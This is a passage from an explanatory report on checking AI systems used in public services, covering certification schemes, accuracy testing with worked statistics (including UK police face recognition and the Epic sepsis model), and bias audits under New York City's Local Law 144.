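| Are its errors more common in one group? | Not established | Not established by a test for biased language |
| Has it harmed anyone? | Not established, though the supplier should have a way to handle problems | Not established |

An agent that passes every test can still fail in use. If it resists all of 3,000 randomly chosen attacks, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of similar attacks would succeed. An agent that faced 100,000 such attacks a year could still fail nearly 100 times. The office also can't tell from the result how the agent would handle a new kind of attack, or how often it gives an honest claimant the wrong deadline.

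### Do certified companies do better?

A certificate could still be a useful sign of quality if good companies were more likely to have one. The evidence from other fields is mixed.

Benjamin Edelman tested this idea on websites in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011). From a sample of more than half a million sites, he compared those that held a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with those that didn't, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor ran automated tests, such as signing up with a new email address and counting the spam that followed. It rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe sites untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others. The certified sites still did worse when Edelman compared them only with other complex commercial sites.

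His explanation is that the seal was easy to get and most valuable to companies that customers had reason to distrust, such as sites that sold their customers' email addresses. Well-known shops hardly needed one. The certificate should have helped buyers avoid the bad sellers in Akerlof's problem, but it attracted those sellers instead. Sites with a seal from BBBOnLine, a competing scheme that checked applicants more carefully, were slightly safer than average.

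The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRUSTe, because its seal concerned privacy practices and not every danger that SiteAdvisor looked for. But in 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013 while telling the public that it rechecked every company each year. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. A buyer should therefore ask for the date of the last surveillance visit as well as the date on the certificate.

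Even regular visits by a certifier can miss fraud, as happened with Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), the French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP's implants. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the certifier visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence before the auditors arrived. Invoices for the silicone might have exposed the fraud, but the court held that certifiers had no general duty to examine them unless there were signs of a problem.

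One fraud shows which checks were missing, though not how often certified companies cheat. The EU's 2017 medical device law requires certifiers to make unannounced visits to manufacturers of higher-risk devices at least once every five years, and to test samples of their products. Unannounced test claims could serve the same purpose for AI.

ISO 9001, a quality management standard that works much like ISO/IEC 42001, has a better record. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching adopters of the standard with similar non-adopters. The adopters were much more likely to survive. Among the surviving companies, sales, employment and average pay grew faster at the adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

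These results are encouraging, but Levine and Toffel did not measure whether the companies' products got better. Many large customers buy only from suppliers with an ISO 9001 certificate, so the certificate alone could raise sales. Companies already planning to expand may also have been more likely to seek certification, and matching can't fully correct for this.

Edelman's findings and those of Levine and Toffel differ partly because ISO 9001 certification is harder to get than a TRUSTe seal was. To be certified, a company has to run a quality system and let auditors inspect it. Another reason is that Edelman asked whether certified sites were better than others, while Levine and Toffel asked whether companies did better after adopting a standard.

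Under a single scheme, certified vendors can perform worse than uncertified ones even if certification has improved them. Suppose vendors with poor models are the keenest to get certified. Before certification, their models wrongly flag 14% of honest claimants, against 9% for other vendors. The audits push them to improve, and their rate falls to 11%. A study like Edelman's would find that certified vendors are worse, at 11% against 9%, while a study like Levine and Toffel's would find that certification cut the rate of wrongful flags by three percentage points. The benefits office choosing a vendor needs the first finding, and a government deciding whether to encourage certification needs the second.

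No study, including research from 2025 and 2026, appears to have compared errors or harm between certified and uncertified AI systems, or measured them before and after certification. The schemes are so new that few companies have completed a three-year certification cycle. Uncertified companies may already be hard to find for comparison among the largest suppliers, since CEPA lists Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

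Smaller vendors would be easier to study. A government could offer to pay for certification, choose half of the applicants at random to be certified first, and test every applicant's model on the same set of claims before the audits and a year later. Because of the random choice, a difference between the groups could not be due to which vendors sought certification. Until someone runs such a study, the benefits office has no good reason to accept a certificate in place of the accuracy test in its contract.

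## Measuring accuracy before and during use

The benefits office's contract limits how often ClaimScore may wrongly flag people, but the office still has to plan the test. Before anyone runs the model, the office should write down which claims it will use, how it will establish the true answers, which errors it will count, which groups it will report results for, and what counts as passing, so that nobody can later choose a definition of error that makes the model look better.

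### Planning the test

The test claims should resemble those the model will score next year. They should not include claims Fellgate used for training, because a model can do well on those by memorising them. If a random sample would contain only a few people from a small group, the office can pick more of them and give each one less weight in the overall figure.

Establishing the true answers is often the hardest part of measuring accuracy. Two investigators could examine each claim without seeing the model's score, and a third could settle their disagreements. If they still get a claim wrong and the model gets it right, the test will count the error as the model's. Suppose 1,000 claims include 250 overpayments, and the investigators miss 50 of these. The model flags 45 of the 750 correctly paid claims, or 6%. It also flags 35 of the 50 overpayments that the investigators missed. The test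 therefore counts 80 wrong flags among 800 claims recorded as correctly paid, or 10%, and the model fails even though 35 of those flags were right.

The office should measure the model's *false-positive rate* (the share of correctly paid claims that it flags) and its *precision*, or positive predictive value (the share of its flags that are right). It should also measure *sensitivity*, the share of overpaid claims that the model flags, which equals 100% minus the false-negative rate.

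The office should calculate these for each group it named in advance, and for combinations such as women with irregular earnings. An impact ratio, which compares how often the model selects people from each group, can be calculated without knowing the correct answers and belongs in an outcome audit.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a system screens 100,000 people for a problem that 1% of them have. Its sensitivity is 90% and its false-positive rate is 2%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 people with the problem and 1,980 of the 99,000 without it. Only 900 of the 2,880 people flagged have the problem, so the system's precision is 31%.

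The general formula, with p for the share of people who have the problem, is:

Precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p))

If 10% of people had the problem, the same system would raise 9,000 true alarms and 1,800 false ones, so 83% of its alarms would be right. If half had it, 98% would be right. A vendor whose test set contains equal numbers of good and bad cases could therefore truthfully report 98% precision for a system that will be wrong in more than two-thirds of its alarms in use. A buyer should ask for the sensitivity and false-positive rate, and calculate precision from its own estimate of p.

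### How many cases are enough

A system that makes no errors in a test may still make them in use. If its true error rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of getting through 300 cases without an error, so a rate of about 1% is still plausible after such a test. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible error rate after a test with no errors is three divided by the number of cases.

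When there are some errors, a *Wilson interval* gives the range of true rates that fit the result. For an observed rate r in n cases, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a model makes 4 errors in 100 cases from a small group, the observed error rate is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 9.8%. With 40 errors in 1,000 cases, it would run from 3.0% to 5.4%. Error rates are therefore often least certain for the smallest groups, and a report that gives only "4%" for everyone doesn't show this. A cautious rule is to pass a system only if the top of the interval is below the maximum allowed error rate.

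These calculations assume that the cases are independent. A tester learns less from ten photographs of one person than from one photograph each of ten people, because software that gets a face wrong once will probably get it wrong again.

### Why results change in use

In 2021, hundreds of American hospitals were using a model from Epic, a medical records software company, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 (7%) of those stays.

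Epic's sepsis model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, but only 843 of these involved sepsis, a precision of 12%. Its sensitivity was 33% and its false-positive rate was 17%. Epic had reported in its documents a 76% to 83% chance that the model would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it. Wong and colleagues measured 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

Timing can explain a gap of this kind. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the model did well when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but only about as well as guessing when they counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The model could use evidence of what doctors were already doing, such as ordering a blood test, so a high score often came too late to give them new information. The benefits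 office should likewise test ClaimScore only on information available before a caseworker becomes suspicious.

Patients can change too. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the Michigan hospital turned off the sepsis alerts in April 2020, after Covid-19 changed the mix of patients and the model began raising false alarms. Such a change over time is called *drift*. An office can look for drift with little effort by checking each month what share of claims the model flags. If the share jumps from 5% to 9%, the model hasn't necessarily become worse, but the office has good reason to repeat the full test early.

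The 2021 results are no guide to Epic's current product. Casey Ross reported in STAT in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of sepsis, and begun recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. Training on local data should help with differences between hospitals, but each hospital still needs to test the resulting version.

Measuring accuracy is also difficult because organisations often learn whether a system was right only for the people it selects. In London, according to POST, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct, a precision of 99.5%. But nobody knows how many wanted people walked past without triggering an alert, so nobody can calculate the cameras' sensitivity.

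The benefits office can estimate, perhaps only roughly, how many overpayments the model misses by investigating a random sample of unflagged claims. Suppose the model flags 500 of 10,000 claims, and 300 of these turn out to be overpayments. The office investigates 190 of the other 9,500 and finds four more overpayments. That suggests the model missed about 200 and has a sensitivity of 60%. But the Wilson interval for four in 190 runs from 0.8% to 5.3%, so the model could have missed anywhere from about 80 to 500, and its sensitivity could be anywhere from 37% to 79%.

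### Testing face recognition

Buyers of face recognition can start with tests by NIST, the American standards institute, which runs all the algorithms developers submit on the same secret photographs. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms and found that false-positive rates were often 10 to 100 times as high for some groups as for others. A few of the algorithms for searching databases showed no detectable difference in false-positive rates.

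The accuracy of facial recognition still differs widely between demographic groups. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) cites a Federation of American Scientists finding that the best-performing system as of March 2025 produced 358 false positives among West African women over 65 for every one among Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

NIST's results help buyers choose an algorithm, but a police force also needs to know how the algorithm will perform at the settings officers use. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), the police in London and South Wales knew from NIST that their NEC software performed well, but went to the NPL to find out how well it worked for their own purposes. The NPL later reused the photographs from that study to test the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database.

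The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the Cognitec test. The laboratory had photographs of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 police custody photographs, with equal numbers from each of six combinations of ethnicity and sex. The database included another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others. In those 3,914, any match above the threshold was false.

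| Match threshold | Searches that found the right person | False matches, everyone | Black women | Black men | Asian people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 43.7% | 11.6% |

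The 5.5% false-positive rate for Black people that made the news, measured at a threshold of 0.80, is an average of the rates for Black women (9.9%) and Black men (0.4%). At the same threshold, the rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

These gaps are more serious when most of the people police search for are not in the database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for unknown Black women at 0.80, and only 100 of the women are in the database. The software would find about 99 of them, but it would also return a false match in about 89 of the other 900 searches. Just over half of the searches with a result would include the right person. The same number of searches for white women would produce about 99 correct results and one false one.

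A false match mainly affects the innocent person whose photograph comes up, who usually belongs to the same group as the person police are looking for. The laboratory estimated which groups these innocent people would come from if the threshold were 0.70 and searches followed the pattern of arrests. Black women would make up 9% of the top false matches, although they accounted for 1% of arrests. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of arrests.

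At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found only 83% of the Black men in the database, compared with 99% of the Asian men. A higher threshold can therefore protect innocent people in every group but leave police less able to identify suspects from one of them.

### What the test could not settle

The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. This is a weak test, because a smaller study finds fewer significant differences. At a threshold of 0.85, the false-positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people, but the study was too small to show that this gap was not due to chance.

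Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* similarly reports that another product showed no significant differences at two of the three thresholds the laboratory examined. A stricter rule would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require evidence that the real gap is smaller.

The size of the database also matters, because each extra photograph could show a lookalike. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, roughly 100 times as many as the test database. If each image carried the same small, independent risk of a false match, an overall rate of 0.2% in the test would become about 19% in a police search. The real increase is probably smaller, since some faces account for most of the errors and the police database holds a different mix of people. The rates in the table still can't be taken as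 the rates in police work.

Police images are also often worse than the volunteers' photographs. In Scotland, inspectors found that a "sizeable portion" of custody images from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for forensic face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. An earlier inspection report, HMICS's *Audit and Assurance Review of the use of the Facial Search functionality*, avoided the term "facial recognition" because the resolution of the police images was too low.

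### The argument over the threshold

The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold in September 2024, when police chiefs learned of the bias, but lowered it again a month later. Wilding and Boffey reported that the council and the Home Office would not say which threshold police now use. The Home Office did say that, at the police setting, the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. This suggests a threshold of 0.80 or below, because the rate reached 99% only in that range in the laboratory's test. The differences between groups were large at those thresholds.

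On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. In police work, it cut the share of searches that returned a possible match by three-quarters. Most of the lost matches may have been false, in which case the change did what the chiefs wanted. But blurred CCTV images may give even correct matches a low score, which would mean police lost many useful leads. The published figures are consistent with either explanation, or a mixture of the two.

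Police could have taken a few hundred closed cases in which other evidence had established who the person was, and run the original images at both thresholds. This would have shown how many correct leads the higher threshold lost for each false match it prevented. Instead, forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council gave way without knowing that number.

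The reversal left officers' own checks as the main protection, although updating the software might also have helped. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec released the police version, 5.5, in 2020 and had since reached version 5.9. Without a test on the same photographs, it is unclear whether an update would have fixed the problem.

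### What followed in 2026

When the results came out in December 2025, the APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. Officers arrested Alvi Choudhury in January 2026, two months after police documents said that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database.

Regulators then began looking at how forces used the technology. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says that Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias problems. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* says that the ICO's audits of several forces, reported in August, found mixed compliance with data protection law.

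CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, says the police inspectorate's November report put the number of searches of stored images at 291,341 in the year to March 2026, and that 74% of them, about 215,000, returned at least one possible match. The inspectors also found that police did not always record how they used the results. Without those records, nobody can work out what share of the matches were correct, or whether that share was lower for Black women than for white men.

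In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), ministers promised independent testing for bias and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. They also said that forces could start using a replacement algorithm in 2027, more than two years after police chiefs learned of the current one's bias.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports laboratory tests of the replacement software, from the French company Idemia. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 (Idemia uses a different scale from Cognitec), the software found every person who was in the database and returned no false matches. Cognitec's software had no such range on the same photographs.

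The Home Office goes too far, however, when it calls the new algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The test included only 60 Black women, and even with no errors among them, as many as 5% of Black women could still be prone to false matches. Group differences also reappeared outside the ideal range. At a threshold of 7,727, the software found 95.3% of Black men but only 90.2% of Black women. A force that changed the threshold to suit poor images or a larger database might therefore bring back a bias that the laboratory did not find at the recommended settings.

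Before the rollout, the Home Office could test the Idemia software by running old CCTV stills from solved cases against the full database, and publish the results for each group and threshold. The test should include cases in which the culprit had no photograph on file, because any match in those cases is false. After the rollout, forces could record whether each match turned out to be right, so that later debates about the threshold could start from a count of correct and false leads.

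## Auditing outcomes for unequal effects

After a year of using ClaimScore, the benefits office will have records of whom the model flagged, whose payments stopped and who appealed. A common kind of outcome audit uses records like these to compare how a system's decisions affected different groups, such as women and men.

Most experience with comparing outcomes across groups comes from hiring. American regulators have compared employers' selection rates for decades, and since July 2023 New York City has required some employers to publish these rates for their hiring software.

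### Deciding whom and what to count

An auditor has to choose which decision to examine. Suppose a retailer uses software to select applicants for interviews. The software might pick women and men at the same rate, and managers might then offer most of the jobs to men. An audit of the software alone would show no gap, and an audit of job offers alone wouldn't show that the managers caused it. If the records allow it, the auditor should follow applicants through every stage.

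The audit should include everyone the process could have affected. If the software scores a recorded video interview and a fifth of applicants give up before the end, an audit of only the finished interviews leaves out the people who may have had the most trouble with the format.

The result of an audit can also depend on which outcome the auditor counts. Hiring software selects people for something they want, whereas ClaimScore flags claimants for an investigation they would rather avoid. Suppose it flags 10% of claimants with irregular earnings and 5% of those with steady earnings. Claimants with irregular earnings are then twice as likely to face an investigation. If the auditor instead compared the percentages of claimants who were not flagged, 90% and 95%, the groups would look almost the same.

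The auditor also needs to know which group each person belongs to. An employer can ask applicants and keep the answers away from whoever makes the decision, but some employers don't ask. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked on audits under New York's law or knew the field well. One described clients who had not recorded ethnicity or gender "because it's sensitive" and claimed that their software therefore couldn't be biased. But software can put women at a disadvantage without data on anyone's sex, for example by marking down career breaks, and an employer without that data has no way to detect the effect.

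Some auditors fill in missing demographic data by guessing people's sex or ethnicity from their names, although New York's rules prohibit this. One client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half of Americans are. That assumption can't produce a selection rate for women, because nobody knows which successful applicants were women.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

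A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants that the software selects. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the rates are 50% and 40%. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate, so the women's impact ratio is 40/50, or 0.80.

Under the *four-fifths rule*, American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection process disadvantages a group. The ratio for women in this example is exactly 0.80, and it would have dropped to 0.78 if the software had picked one fewer woman. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many federal laws against discrimination at work, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer may be able to justify a process that falls below the threshold, and may still be breaking the law if its ratio is higher.

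The rule helps detect *disparate impact*, the American term for indirect discrimination, which need not be intentional. The future of this protection is uncertain. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking it. States can still act on their own. Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

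### Could the gap be due to chance?

Even software that treats everyone alike will sometimes pick more men than women. To see whether a gap is larger than luck would normally produce, an auditor can calculate:

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √(r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and r is the selection rate for both groups combined. Auditors often call a gap statistically significant if z is above 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction only about 5% of the time.

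If the software picks 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio is 0.80 and z is about 1.4. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time, so the evidence of unequal treatment is weak. If it picks 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, the impact ratio is still 0.80, but z is about 4.5. Chance would produce a gap at least this large less than one time in 100,000.

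The four-fifths rule doesn't account for the number of applicants, so it can raise false alarms in small groups. If 50 men and 50 women apply and each has a 50% chance of selection, one group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the other's about a quarter of the time by chance. In very large groups, significance tests can flag gaps that are too small to matter much. With 50,000 men and 50,000 women, selection rates of 50% and 49% give a statistically significant z of about 3.2, although the ratio of the rates is 0.98 and few people would call the gap serious. An auditor should therefore report both the size of the gap and whether it is significant.

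Comparing many groups also increases the chance of a false alarm. The American categories for sex and for race or ethnicity give 14 combinations, such as Asian women. If an auditor compared 13 of them with the remaining one, in independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of finding at least one significant gap would be about 49% even if the software treated every group equally. Auditors can reduce this risk by naming the most important comparisons in advance and checking surprising results against the next year's data.

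Impact ratios make this worse because they compare each group with whichever group has the highest rate. That group's rate may be high partly by luck, so the comparison tends to exaggerate the gaps. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that choosing the comparison group this way throws the validity of the test "out the window".

### When nobody knows who some applicants are

Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply to the retailer, and the software picks 200 of the men and 172 of the women. The rates are 50% and 43%, and the ratio is 0.86, which passes the four-fifths rule. (The gap is nevertheless just significant, with a z of 1.98.) But another 200 applicants did not state their sex, and the software picked 60 of them. The result could change a great deal depending on who they are:

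| The 200 unknown applicants | Men's rate | Women's rate | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 50.0% | 43.0% | 0.86 |
| 100 men and 100 women, with 30 selected from each | 46.0% | 40.4% | 0.88 |
| 100 men and 100 women, and all 60 selected are men | 52.0% | 34.4% | 0.66 |
| 100 men and 100 women, and all 60 selected are women | 40.0% | 46.4% | 0.86, with men behind |
| The 60 selected are all men, the 140 rejected all women | 56.5% | 31.9% | 0.56 |

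The most extreme cases are unlikely, but an auditor who reports only 0.86 hides how much the result depends on a fifth of the applicants. The auditor should report the range, then try to narrow it, for example by asking the missing applicants again.

The software also picked a smaller share of the applicants whose sex was unknown, 30% compared with 46.5% of everyone else. People who decline to state their sex may leave other questions blank as well. Or the software may mark down incomplete forms, which would be worth knowing whatever the applicants' sex.

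### Looking for causes

An impact ratio can reveal a gap but can't explain it. Suppose the retailer has two kinds of job, and the auditor splits up the 800 applicants whose sex is known:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 180 of 300 (60%) | 138 of 230 (60%) |
| Head office | 20 of 100 (20%) | 34 of 170 (20%) |
| Both | 200 of 400 (50%) | 172 of 400 (43%) |

The software selects men and women at the same rate for each job. Women have a lower rate overall because more of them applied to head office, where competition is tougher. Changing the model would not address this. The retailer might instead ask whether its warehouse advertisements discourage women from applying.

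If the gap had appeared within each job, the auditor would need to find out which information lowered women's scores. If it was career breaks, for example, the auditor would then need to check whether people who have taken them do the job less well. Burrows argues that civil rights law applies the same test to any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

Comparing the software with whatever it replaced is also useful. If managers used to interview women at 0.60 times the rate of men, software with a ratio of 0.75 has a serious gap but is still an improvement. An employer that kept no records before it bought the software can't make this comparison.

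### Why equal selection rates are not enough

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group could do it well. Hiring software picks 50 men, 45 of whom are suitable. It also picks 50 women, but it judges their applications no better than chance, so only 25 are suitable.

The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00, but a suitable man has a 90% chance of an interview and a suitable woman only 50%. Managers will also meet 25 unsuitable women and five unsuitable men, and may wrongly conclude that women are worse at the job. To find this problem, an auditor needs an accuracy test that includes a random sample of rejected applicants, whom experienced recruiters could assess.

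Software that judges men and women equally well can also select men at a higher rate if more of the suitable applicants are men. The retailer would still have to ask why fewer suitable women applied, and whether its idea of "suitable" is sound.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in December 2021 and enforced since 5 July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. It bans employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least 10 business days before using it.

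According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), auditors must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 for Black women and keep using the tool without violating it, though the employer might be violating other laws. Supporters hoped that publicity would lead job seekers to avoid employers with bad results, and employers to demand fairer products from their suppliers. This depends on four conditions, and researchers have found problems with each: the ratios have to be meaningful, the law has to cover the tools that matter, people have to be able to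 find the reports, and the city has to catch employers that ignore the rules.

### Problems with the numbers

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every report they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 44 reports covered 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

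An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.80. This conflicts less with the later study's 53% than it appears to, because that figure counts every audit with at least one low ratio, and an audit can contain more than 20 ratios. The later study also had many more reports.

Neither figure is a reliable measure of how biased the tools are, partly because so much information about applicants is missing. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits it was unknown for far more applicants than not. To see how much this mattered, they took each group in turn and supposed that all the unknown applicants belonged to it. If s of a group's n known applicants succeeded and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate must lie between:

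s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

They then divided both limits by the highest reported selection rate. For the women in the retailer example, this gives an impact ratio between 0.57 and 1.24. Of the published ratios that allowed this calculation, 70% could have been below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the share that could have been below 0.80 fell to 28%. That is still a worst case, because it makes no assumption about which of the unknown applicants succeeded.

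Some audits did not use data from real applicants. The city allows artificial test data if there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Every group then has the same chance of a high score, so any gap between groups is due to luck and provides no information about the tool.

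Real data can also mislead, because auditors may pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose ten employers each consider 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Nine of them select half of each group, while the tenth selects half of the men and a fifth of the women. The tenth employer's impact ratio is 0.40, but the pooled ratio is 0.94, and all ten employers could publish the pooled figure. Gerchick and colleagues found what seemed to be the same underlying results in reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other employers. Pooling is legal and might explain the match, but readers could rarely tell how much of the data in a report came from the employer that posted it.

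For tools that give scores, comparing how often each group scores above the median can also miss disparities. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two groups' rates is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 150 of those are men, women are selected at a third of the men's rate. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring gaps at all points in the range of scores. An employer could start with the cut-off it uses.

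An auditor may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules* notes that the report must still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. Wright and colleagues found that reports omitted a fifth of all impact ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. A minimum number of people would make more sense than a percentage. There is good reason not to calculate a ratio from four people, but in an audit of 100,000 applicants the 2% rule also lets an auditor leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough to give a fairly precise result.

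The law also doesn't require auditors to check for bias by age, disability or pregnancy, and almost none of the reports did.

### Who decides whether the law applies

A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. A company that gives a tool's score 60% of the weight and a manager's opinion 40% therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same tool but weights them 45% and 55% doesn't. Applicants can't see these weights, and a manager who always agrees with the score may not be much of a safeguard.

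Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the definition, and nobody routinely checks their decisions. During the public consultation, civil society groups warned that employers would use the definition to exempt themselves, while industry groups asked the city to keep it. According to Groves and colleagues, lobbying narrowed the definition so much that most companies considered their tools exempt.

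In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students to test what a job seeker could find by searching for up to half an hour per employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Most of the employers had hired Cornell University graduates, so the results may not apply to other kinds of work.

A missing report does not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted the report somewhere obscure, or be withholding an unflattering one. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them.

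One company replied that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The law therefore affected at least one employer, but the reply doesn't show whether its applicants were better off, because the human recruiters who may have assessed them instead could have been more or less biased than the software.

Wright and colleagues suggest that the law should cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Many more employers would then need audits, including some whose recruiters pay little attention to the software. But regulators and applicants could tell much more easily which employers have to publish audits.

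### Publishing only the good results

Employers may post their reports anywhere on the employment section of their websites, and the city keeps no public collection of them. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for reports and often found that an employer had posted its new report at the old one's URL, which erased the previous year's results. Of the 25 reports they had for 2023, they found a 2024 successor for only 13.

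The reports that remain public may be unusually favourable. Auditors told the researchers that some clients had paid for an audit, accepted that the law covered their tool, and then declined to publish the results. One employer took down a report showing impact ratios below 0.80 in two categories, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

An employer with a bad result has a financial reason to hide it. The fine for each violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and the published ratio would be evidence against the employer. Adding a minimum ratio to the law could give employers more reason to hide bad results unless the city also made reports harder to hide.

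Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the regulator, which would keep old and new reports in one public place. They also want employers to register an audit before they start using a tool. Employers could then no longer commission an audit and publish it only if the result is good, but they could still claim that their tool is exempt.

### Enforcement

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but applicants rarely have enough information to complain. They may not know that software rejected them, let alone how much weight the employer gave its score. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head at the time told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and had not received many complaints.

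The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. A small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers are obeying the law.

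The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where employers had posted the results. These are not court findings, and the comparison excluded employers that had published nothing.

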